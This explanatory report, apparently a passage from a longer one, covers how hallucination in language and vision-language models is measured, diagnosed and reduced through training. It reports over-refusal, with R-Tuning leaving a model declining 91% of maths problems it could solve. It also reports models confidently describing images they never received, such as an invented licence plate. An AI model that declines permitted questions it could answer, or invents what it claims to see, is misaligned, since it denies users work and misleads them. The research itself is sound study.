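For each image question, human annotators wrote a list of facts and marked some of them as essential. A judge model then gives each response two verdicts. A response passes on coverage if it includes the essential facts, and on no-contradiction if nothing in it conflicts with the list, the image or common knowledge. It counts as accurate only if it passes both.

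A very short answer fails because it misses essential facts, and a very long one risks a contradiction. In one example, a model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it placed the artist's name in white text inside the mural, when the name is in black text below it. The separate verdicts on coverage and contradiction also show differences that the combined accuracy hides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% to 59.9%), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% to 58.8%). Their accuracies were close, at 46.9% and 44.1%.

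The Grounding test has a similar safeguard for text. A model asked why a company's revenue fell could write that the company "faced challenges", which any document about falling revenue would support. Judge models disqualify such replies because they do not answer the question.

The judges make many errors, whether they check responses against images or documents. When Cheng and colleagues compared the image judge with human annotators, its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts, was 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions. When it flagged a contradiction, humans agreed only 63% of the time. The two judges chosen for Grounding, which check text against a document, had macro F1 scores of about 65 on 320 human-rated examples. The samples differ, so these scores don't show which task is harder.

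A model's scores on the leaderboard's Parametric and Multimodal tests are not directly comparable, because they depend on how the researchers built each test. For Parametric, they kept only questions that five openly released models had all failed, and for Multimodal, they required a response to pass two verdicts at once. A different filter or a more lenient rubric would change the scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 on Parametric and 46.1 on Multimodal, but this gap doesn't establish that it recalls facts better than it interprets images. The difference between two models on one test is more informative, because the questions and scoring stay the same.

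| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 63.2 ± 2.0 | 76.4 ± 1.8 | +13.2 |
| Search | 63.9 ± 2.0 | 83.8 ± 1.6 | +19.9 |
| Grounding | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 69.0 ± 2.1 | −5.2 |
| Multimodal | 46.9 ± 3.6 | 46.1 ± 3.6 | −0.8 |

The newer model recalled far more facts but did no better with images. The 95% confidence intervals are consistent with a true gain of about four points on Multimodal, but not thirteen. The Grounding score fell, so neither test that supplies the source, whether a document or a picture, showed an improvement, while recall and search scores rose sharply. This pattern would be expected if the main difference is between using a supplied source and relying on memory, rather than between images and text.

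One pair of models from one company is not enough to establish that, but a second pair shows the same pattern. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0 on Parametric and GPT-5 scored 55.8, but their Multimodal scores were close, at 41.5 and 44.1. Caution explains part of the Parametric gap, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer two-thirds of the closed-book questions. Even so, a model can evidently be much worse than another at answering from memory and score nearly as well on images.

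### Scores without the image

Visual grounding requires a correct answer to come from the image, and none of these tests shows whether it did. The simplest check is an image-removal test, in which an evaluator asks the same question without the image and measures how much the score drops.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on leading models. The Stanford researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that do not exist, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" They sent the questions to versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude without an image or any warning that one was missing. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate reading "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. Without being shown a microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude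 Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

A mirage is an answer about an image that the model never received. It is distinguished from a hallucination because it can be correct, for instance when the question gives the answer away. Mirages are still a serious fault in ordinary use, since an upload can fail without the user noticing. The models produced fewer mirages in consumer chat apps than through developer APIs, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence had the same effect, pushing most models to mirage rates between 90% and 100%.

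The researchers then removed the images from six established benchmarks, three medical and three general, two of which use video. Without the images, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

Researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark about chest X-rays. It beat every leading vision-language model on held-out questions and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned which answers tend to follow which questions, just as a model can learn that "2" is a good answer to "How many". A model can therefore score very high on this benchmark without seeing the X-rays, so the result is little evidence of how well anyone reads them.

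The wording of the prompt also mattered. To find questions that can be answered without the image, some benchmark designers tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when the researchers left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, a college-level benchmark, it scored higher without the instruction in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if an image were present draws on patterns it does not use when told to guess. They did not examine the model's internals, so the reason remains open. Whatever the reason, a test that asks for guesses underestimates how much of a benchmark a model can answer without images.

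### How much the blind scores prove

The 70% to 80% figure needs some care. It makes no allowance for luck. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, where coin flips are right half the time. A model that scored 80% with the images and flipped coins without them would appear to keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Subtracting the chance score from both numbers gives a fairer measure:

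share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without the images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. Its accuracy without images was therefore 71% of its accuracy with them, or 57% after correcting both scores for guessing.

The paper's counts also fit poorly with one of its broader claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the MicroVQA questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the gain of about 37 points was larger than its accuracy without images. Its counts on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA show a similar pattern. Reliance on text was widespread but varied considerably between models.

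The prompts also encouraged models to answer without a picture. For most of the benchmarks, they required the model to select exactly one option and named the dataset. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset raises accuracy by itself, possibly because models have seen some of the questions in training. The six-benchmark experiment therefore measures how answerable the questions are without a picture. Phantom-0 gives better evidence of whether a model will pretend to see one.

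The proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image, then scores the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, where random choice among five options would give 20%, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

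That collapse does not mean that the original scores came almost entirely from answering without the images. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean discards many sound questions because of lucky guesses. It also keeps the questions on which a model's text-based guess was wrong, and a model that repeats such guesses scores below chance. The remaining questions are probably also harder than the original test. The researchers accept that the cleaned scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the cleaning.

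They also report that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five of 428 questions. On MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten of 514 questions. Differences this small could easily reverse with another sample.

In a follow-up study, *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that two mechanisms inside a model produce mirages. With a textual bias, the model answers from the question's wording alone. With a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of something it was never shown and answers from that. The distinction would matter for benchmark design because rewriting questions to remove verbal clues could stop the first mechanism but not the second.

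To look for traces of this, Ben-Levi and colleagues labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They reworded questions about the same image until a model gave both mirage-like and other responses. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal numbers while the image was present. On radiology questions, the probes were right 72% to 75% of the time in the two models tested, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the response was right about 60% of the time. The probes did worse on two benchmarks whose questions contain more text, which the researchers attribute to a mixture of the two mechanisms.

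They also measured how much the wording alone helps, by comparing the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given an empty prompt, "What is the answer?":

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | empty prompt)

For one of the models, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology questions, where the text made the right answer less likely. A spurious image seems the more plausible explanation for the radiology results.

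The labels are the weak point because a model can give the same answer in two ways. It may answer "four towers" from memory when the image is missing and by counting the towers when the image is there. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic, and they describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis in their limitations section. The probes do show a difference inside the models between the two groups of answers, but nobody has yet shown that changing it would change the models' answers.

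### Controls for a visual score

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) use the most thorough set of controls so far. They ask each question four times, with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and a wrong image of another kind. For a question about a chest X-ray, these might be the right patient's X-ray, a black square, another patient's X-ray, and a scanned invoice.

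The wrong image of the same kind is the hardest control to pass. A developer can train a model to notice a black image. After such training, Ahmed and colleagues found that black images no longer produced mirages, and most of the remaining mirages occurred with wrong images of the same kind. This control is also the hardest to score, because another patient's X-ray may happen to show what the question asks about. Their two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with black images. The judge model receives a caption of the image that the tested model saw, so that it doesn't penalise an accurate description of the wrong image.

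Their results also show why a single figure for blind accuracy can mislead. At least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image, but across ten subject areas the accuracy gained from the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points. They express the underlying quantity as conditional mutual information:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is uncertainty, A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. The formula measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If every bridge in a test had two towers, the value would be zero, and scores on that test could not distinguish a model that counts towers from one that always outputs "two".

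A closed-book text score doesn't need controls that remove or swap the source, because there is no source and the test is meant to measure answers from memory. A visual score needs at least two controls. In the first, the image is removed, the model is not told to guess, and the score is corrected for chance. In the second, the image is replaced with a similar but wrong one. A document score needs the same two controls applied to the article, because a model may already know what the article says. Every kind of test also needs coverage reported beside errors, refusals counted separately, and yes-or-no answers checked for bias.

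Even a large drop in accuracy when the image is removed does not prove that a model used the right detail in it. A model that recognises the Rio–Antirrio Bridge and recalls how many towers it has will fail without the photo and change its answer when shown another bridge, so it passes both controls without counting the towers. To catch this, the evaluator has to change the detail being tested and leave the rest of the image alone, as Vo and colleagues did when they added a leg to pictures of animals.

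## Finding where the error enters

A test score shows how often a model is wrong, but not why. To find the cause, a developer can change one thing at a time, such as the wording of a question or a detail in a photo, and see whether the answer changes. The useful changes depend on where the answer should have come from.

### Diagnosing a wrong date

Suppose a text-only model answers that the Rio–Antirrio Bridge opened in 1998. It may never have learned the date, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it for this question. If the user pasted in an article that gives the date, the model may have ignored it. Three tests help to separate these cases:

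1. Rephrase the question, with no document attached. The developer might ask when traffic first crossed the bridge, or whether it opened before or after the Athens Olympics. If most wordings produce 2004, the model has learned the date and the original wording failed to bring it out. If the answers scatter over plausible years, it probably never learned the date, and a fact with no pattern behind it leaves only guesses.
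2. Supply a verified passage that contains the date. If the answer changes to 2004, the model lacked the fact or couldn't reach it, and can use it when someone provides it. If the answer is still 1998, the model is not using the passage.
3. Change the date in the passage to a false one, such as 2007, and ask when the bridge opened according to the passage. An answer of 2007 comes from the passage, and an answer of 2004 comes from memory.

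The passage must give a false date because a model that learned the real date in training would otherwise pass the second test without using the passage. The words "according to the passage" are also needed to make the passage the standard for a correct answer.

Across rephrasings of a question, a model that guesses among ten plausible years will give the correct year, 2004, about one time in ten, so a single correct answer is weak evidence of learning. If the model answers 1998 to every wording, it has learned something, but that may be a wrong date or the year construction began.

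### Signals of a familiar name

Researchers can also look inside the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that indicate whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing in a question. They worked mainly with two small versions of Gemma 2 and asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

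They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they computed a separation score:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The features that worked best across types were in the middle layers.

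To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them while the chat version of the model was answering. With a stronger "unknown" feature, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also refuse a question about a famous player. A stronger "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had declined to discuss without the change. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

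These artificial changes were about twice the size of the vector they altered, so on their own they don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use. The opposite experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers removed the "unknown" feature from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The signal therefore seems to affect when the model declines to answer, and a name that merely looks familiar could lead it to invent an answer. But the signal concerns the entity, not the particular fact. A model may recognize the Rio–Antirrio Bridge and place it in Greece without having learned when it opened.

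### Diagnosing a wrong count

Now suppose a vision-language model counts three towers in a photo that clearly shows four. The vision encoder may have lost a tower, the language model may have failed to use what the encoder kept, or an expectation from training or from the prompt may have outweighed the picture. The tests mirror the ones for text:

1. Probe the encoder. The developer trains a simple classifier to predict the number of towers from the encoder's vectors. If it works on new photos, the information is in the vectors and the fault probably lies later. If it fails, the information may be missing, or present in a form too complicated for the classifier.
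2. Edit the image by removing or adding a tower and leaving everything else alone, or swap in a similar photo with a different count. If the answer follows the change, the model is using the picture.
3. Replace the image with an accurate description. If the model now answers correctly, it can do the reasoning, and the fault lies in seeing or in passing on what the encoder saw. If it is still wrong, a better encoder is unlikely to help.

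The tests are most useful together. If an answer stays the same after an edit, the model may not have registered the change, or it may have registered it but not used it. If a probe detects the edit, the first explanation becomes much less likely.

The description should come from someone who has not seen the question, because otherwise it may contain the answer. *Blink*, which introduces a set of visual tests, reports that GPT-4 did well on earlier image benchmarks when given general captions of this kind instead of the images. Those benchmarks evidently needed little more than a good caption. Descriptions can also make a task harder. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) notes that supplying exact coordinates hurt models on some scatter-plot questions in work by Tartaglini and colleagues.

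### Missing from the encoder, or unused?

Early evidence pointed to the encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of images that look clearly different but CLIP represents almost identically. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair qualified if its similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

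Tong and colleagues built a benchmark called MMVP from 150 of these pairs, with 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model had to answer both questions about a pair correctly to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. Every model they tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, while people answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. They then sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation and counting. Larger CLIP-style encoders trained on more data improved on only two of them. Two vision-language models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

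However, those correlations rest on nine data points each, and similar vectors are not necessarily indistinguishable. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32, apart, and a later network might be able to use that difference. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. The researchers switched off parts of attention, the mechanism that lets tokens draw information from one another, in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's vectors contained information the language model could readily use, and that when they made the vectors poorer, the language model could largely make up for the loss.

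In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared encoders directly with the full models built on them. One task uses two photos of the same scene, taken in different light or from different angles. A dot marks a point in the first photo, and the task is to find which of four lettered dots marks the same point in the second. To test the encoder, the researchers picked the lettered dot whose encoder vector was most similar to that of the original point. To test the full model, they asked it for the letter, then asked again with a blank image.

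The table gives their results for DINOv2 paired with a language model called Vicuna.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point in two photos | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which object is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match two artworks by style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

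On the two matching tasks in the first rows, the full model did worse with the pictures than without them. Its preferences among the letters also hardly changed when the image was blank. The researchers found similar drops with three other encoders and with three models widely used at the time.

To locate the fault, they repeated the direct comparison on the vectors leaving the connector and on those inside the language model. The comparison still generally worked, apart from some sharp declines in the final layer, so the information was still present through most of the model. They also trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

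The direct comparison had an advantage, though, because the researchers supplied the locations of the dots. The full model had to find the dots, read the letters and determine what to compare. After training, its language model put more attention on the dots and letters, which suggests that finding them had been part of the difficulty. The experiment therefore shows that the information was available, but not that the full model could easily have used it.

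Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher found a similar fault with much simpler pictures. Each shows the same pattern of points in red and in blue, with one copy shifted, rotated or resized. There are no familiar objects, so knowledge of ordinary scenes can't help. Four open models scored between 47% and 52%, near chance, and one of them answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about rotation. Yet probes recovered the direction of the change 83% to 85% of the time from the encoders and 80% to 86% from the last layer of the language models. When the researchers supplied the points as written coordinates, accuracy was 40 percentage points higher than with pictures. The models had the visual information and could do the reasoning, but did not apply that reasoning to the visual information.

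The average for the encoders does not show how much weaker they are on rotations. Probes were 97% to 100% accurate for shifts and changes of size but only 57% to 78% accurate for rotations, so the encoder may well be partly responsible for errors there. The fault is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored between 77% and 83%, not far below the 84% to 94% that Gazak and colleagues report for untrained people.

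*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise traces chart-reading errors mainly to the hand-off between vision and language. But results vary with the task. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, for outlining objects, useful visual information builds up through the first two-thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. *Blinded by Language* finds that full models trail their own encoders by 10% to 15% at recognising objects but do considerably better at tasks such as counting. So a developer trying to fix a tower count can't assume that the language model is the weak part just because it was for matching dots.

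### When expectations outweigh the picture

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses edited images to separate language hallucination, in which a model relies on assumptions from memory, from visual illusion, in which it misinterprets the image. The researchers wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, 181 of which they had altered by hand, and compared each model's answers across versions. One altered map swaps Delaware and Arizona. GPT-4V answered correctly about Delaware's position without a map, but gave the same answer when shown the altered map, for which it was wrong. The researchers therefore classed the error as language hallucination.

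GPT-4V was the best of the 15 models, but it answered only 31% of the questions correctly for every version of the image. Guan and colleagues attributed about 22% of its failures to language hallucination and 46% to visual illusion, and classed the other 32% as mixed or uncertain.

This split is less informative than it looks. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for the original image and incorrectly for the altered one, its two answers match only if the alteration reversed the correct answer. The label therefore depends on how the researchers designed the pair. A model that failed to detect the swapped states would also give the same answers as one that detected them but still answered from memory.

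*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) adds a useful control to its tests with classic optical illusions by comparing edits that reverse the correct answer with edits that leave it unchanged. A reliable model should change its answer only when the correct answer changes. Many models kept the same answer when the visual evidence changed. Possible causes listed in the paper include low resolution, poorly separated visual features and the language prior, so a repeated answer alone doesn't show that the language prior caused the error.

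The prompt can also introduce a false expectation. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked four questions about each of several thousand images. The table shows the questions for a photo of a baseball game and Qwen2-VL 7B's results on one set of 3,000 images.

| Type of question | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Object is present | Does the image contain a baseball bat? | 92.5% |
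| Object is absent and out of place | Is a statue present in the image? | 97.9% |
| Object is absent but typical | Does the image contain a baseball cap? | 86.8% |
| Question assumes the absent object | What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter? | 59.3% |

A correct response to the last question has to reject the assumption that there is a cap. Another model, Molmo 7B, did so only 29.1% of the time.

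Khayatan and colleagues conclude that vision is rarely at fault, since models do so well on the first two types. But the language prior favours the right answer to both of those, because baseball games usually have bats and rarely have statues. A model could answer them from the general scene without looking for either object. The last two rows are better evidence. The same cap is missing from the same photo, yet performance falls by more than 27 points when the question takes the cap for granted. (The tasks differ a little, since a plain "no" is enough for one while the other requires the model to challenge the user.)

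This suggests a simple test for the tower count. If the user asked, "Which of the three towers is tallest?", the developer can instead ask a neutral question, "How many towers are visible?" A correct answer would suggest that the error came from the original prompt.

### Why inventions come late in long answers

Long descriptions contain more invented objects partly because they contain more objects. But objects near the end are also less reliable, as Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, confirmed with 500 photos and three older open models. They measured where each object appeared in an answer:

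relative position = position of the object's token ÷ length of the answer

They then tested whether length alone was responsible. When they cropped each photo to a central square with about a third of the original area, inventions appeared earlier. Inventions also appeared earlier when they supplied two sentences describing the image and asked for other details, and earlier still when they supplied more sentences. They attribute this to the model running out of things it can recognise but continuing because a description is supposed to be complete.

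Many of the invented objects also came back when the prompt changed, so they were not random slips. Zheng and colleagues gave five different prompts for each image, and only about 30% of the invented mentions were of an object that appeared in a single answer. That figure counts an object once for every answer it appears in, which gives more weight to repeated objects.

Models also attended to different parts of the image when naming different real objects, but their attention was diffuse and similar across invented ones. The researchers made each model add another object to a finished description, which tended to produce an invention, and then flagged earlier objects whose attention patterns were similar to the added object's. For LLaVA-1.5, this method scored 82 at telling invented objects from real ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Relative position alone scored 71.

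These experiments show that context matters, but they don't rule out an effect of length, because a model that invents an object earlier doesn't necessarily invent more objects. If a model's mistakes cluster at the end of its descriptions, a developer can ask about each doubtful object in a new conversation. If the model now answers that the object is absent, its vision is probably good enough, and the pressure to keep writing is the more likely cause of the mistake.

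### When the scene is already text

Researchers can remove vision from the problem by presenting a scene as text. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with artificial worlds, including a grid of rooms with doors, fires and floods. Some of the 839 questions about the grid ask for information in the current text, such as the number of objects. Causal questions ask what would happen next, such as which squares will still be passable as a flood spreads.

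In the grid world, GPT-5.5 answered 0.4% of the read-out questions wrongly and 25.3% of the causal ones. It almost never misread the scene but often failed to work out the consequences. More reasoning did not necessarily help. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causal questions rose from 19.7% to 24.0%.

The difference between reading and inference depends on the task. GPT-5.5's causal error rate was only 1.0% in chess and 0.9% in questions about logs of computer commands. Its main weakness with the logs was uncertainty. It got 23.1% of those questions wrong, typically by giving a definite answer when the log did not contain enough information to support one.

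Written statements inside the scene could also mislead models, much as leading questions did with photos. On one causal level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% with one, even though the notice was accurate. Emmy Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning about what it has observed.

The model received the scene as letters and symbols, so no encoder or connector could lose a detail. The 0.4% error rate on the read-out questions, labelled "perceptual", therefore does not mean that models have solved visual perception.

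*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from three leading families had to transcribe the same grid from two pictures, one using written characters and the other filled squares. They got 84% to 91% of the cells right with characters, but only 60% to 73% with squares. Many cells were empty and easy to classify, and the gap was wider on F1, at 63% to 84% for characters and 29% to 39% for squares. The experiment had a single author, who used consumer chat apps, so the exact figures may not hold up elsewhere. Still, a model that reads characters well can evidently struggle with the same layout drawn as shapes.

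### From symptom to remedy

The table lists text-only errors first, then errors involving images. Several causes can occur together, and a remedy that fits the diagnosis may still fail. When a model encodes visual information but doesn't use it, highlighting the relevant part of the image while the model answers is a promising option. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved accuracy in four model families without further training.

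| Symptom | Likely cause | Plausible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scatter when the question changes wording, but a verified passage fixes them | The model never learned the fact | Retrieve a source, or let the model decline |
| Some wordings produce the right answer consistently | The model learned the fact but doesn't recall it reliably | Train on varied wordings, or retrieve a source |
| Every wording produces the same wrong answer | The model learned a wrong fact or confuses two facts | Retrieve a reliable source, or correct the fact through training |
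| The answer stays the same when the date in the passage changes | The model ignores the passage | State which source wins, or train or decode in favour of the passage |
| A probe of the encoder fails, but an enlarged crop helps | Resizing or encoding lost the detail | Use higher resolution, a crop or a better encoder |
| A probe succeeds and an accurate description helps, but the model fails with the image | The language model doesn't use the visual information | Train the language model on visual tasks, or highlight the relevant region |
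| A probe detects an edit, but the model keeps giving the typical answer | The language prior outweighs the image | Train on edited images, or use decoding that favours the image |
| A neutral question works, but a leading one fails | The prompt outweighs the image | Reword the question, or train the model to reject false assumptions |
| Invented objects cluster late in a description | The model keeps writing after it runs out of things it recognises | Ask for a shorter answer, or check the later objects separately |
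| The model identifies the bridge but gives the wrong opening date, a two-step failure studied by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall* | Recognising the object doesn't trigger recall of the fact | Name the object first, then look up the fact |
| The model reads the scene correctly but predicts the wrong outcome | The inference is faulty | Calculate the outcome with a program, or check each step |

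## Training models to be factual or to use the image

Developers can reduce hallucinations by training a model further, but the result depends on what the training rewards. For a question about when a bridge opened, training can reward answers that agree with an encyclopedia. For a question about how many towers a photo shows, rewarding the right answer may not be enough, because the model can learn to produce it without using the photo.

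### Ranking answers by their facts

Next-token training can penalise a true answer for its wording. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is correct, but the model gets a very large penalty if the training text uses different wording. It would probably get a smaller penalty for spreading its probability over many phrasings and cities, including wrong ones.

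Their alternative, factuality tuning, compares whole answers. They had a model with 7 billion parameters write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, then scored each biography with FActScore, which measures the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. For any two biographies of the same person, the preferred answer was the one with the higher score. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, for a total of up to 13,320 comparisons.

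They trained on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the model currently assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this training. Each fraction shows how much the training has changed an answer's probability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

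The tuned model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat model of the same size, on people left out of the training, and 40% lower on medical questions. It made more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than it had before the preference training, so it was not simply avoiding errors by writing less. No other method in the comparison did both.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from a model, and scores the claim by the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Its results were close to those of the Wikipedia version, but it gives a high score to any mistake the model makes consistently.

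### When better examples make a worse model

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on the most accurate text available can make it less accurate. They let Llama 2 7B consult retrieved documents while writing biographies, which made the biographies much more accurate, and then trained the same model on them to write without documents. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong claims per biography for 183 people.

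| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with documents supplied | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitate the model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitate the document-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Prefer the more factual of its own biographies (DPO) | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Prefer document-based biographies to its own (DPO) | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

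Lin and colleagues think that the document-based biographies contained facts the model didn't know, and that training on them encouraged it to write unfamiliar information. If a model has never learned when the Rio–Antirrio Bridge opened, a training example that gives the year as 2004 may teach it that date, but may also teach it to give a precise year for any bridge, even one whose opening year it doesn't know.

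The imitation results differ by only about two points, which is weak evidence. The gap between the two DPO runs is much larger, but new facts may not explain all of it. The preferred biographies always came from the version with documents and the rejected ones from the version without, so the model could learn to copy the style of the document-based text. It did make more claims, about 48 per biography instead of 36, and all the extra ones were wrong.

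FLAME trains the model on its own answers to requests that need facts, and on human-written answers to other requests, such as those for stories. It also scores factuality separately from helpfulness, because the usual helpfulness rewards favour long, detailed answers, which tend to contain more false claims. FLAME raised the FActScore of a larger Llama 2 model by 5.6 points over standard training, without making the model worse at following general instructions.

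### Rewarding correct answers and tolerating refusals

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well. If only correct answers earn a reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

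They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, without retrieved documents.

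| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitate reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Imitating reference answers made the model stop declining to answer and get fewer questions right, which fits the FLAME result. Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL removed well over half of the wrong answers and lost only about one correct answer per hundred questions. Compared with training on the right-or-wrong reward, it lost nearly six per hundred. Wei and colleagues rank methods mainly by the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. TruthRL trains for this same quantity, so the separate percentages are more informative than its lead on that score.

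Changing the reward for declining to answer changes how often a model declines. On one set of questions, with documents supplied, the model declined 15% of the time when the reward was −0.5, 24% when it was 0 and 34% when it was +0.5. Wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% and then 16%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

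Training a model to imitate refusals can make it decline many questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, an earlier method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it keeps getting wrong. The model had solved 83% of a set of school maths problems before R-Tuning. Afterwards, it declined 91% of them and solved 2%. When trained with TruthRL instead, it solved 85%.

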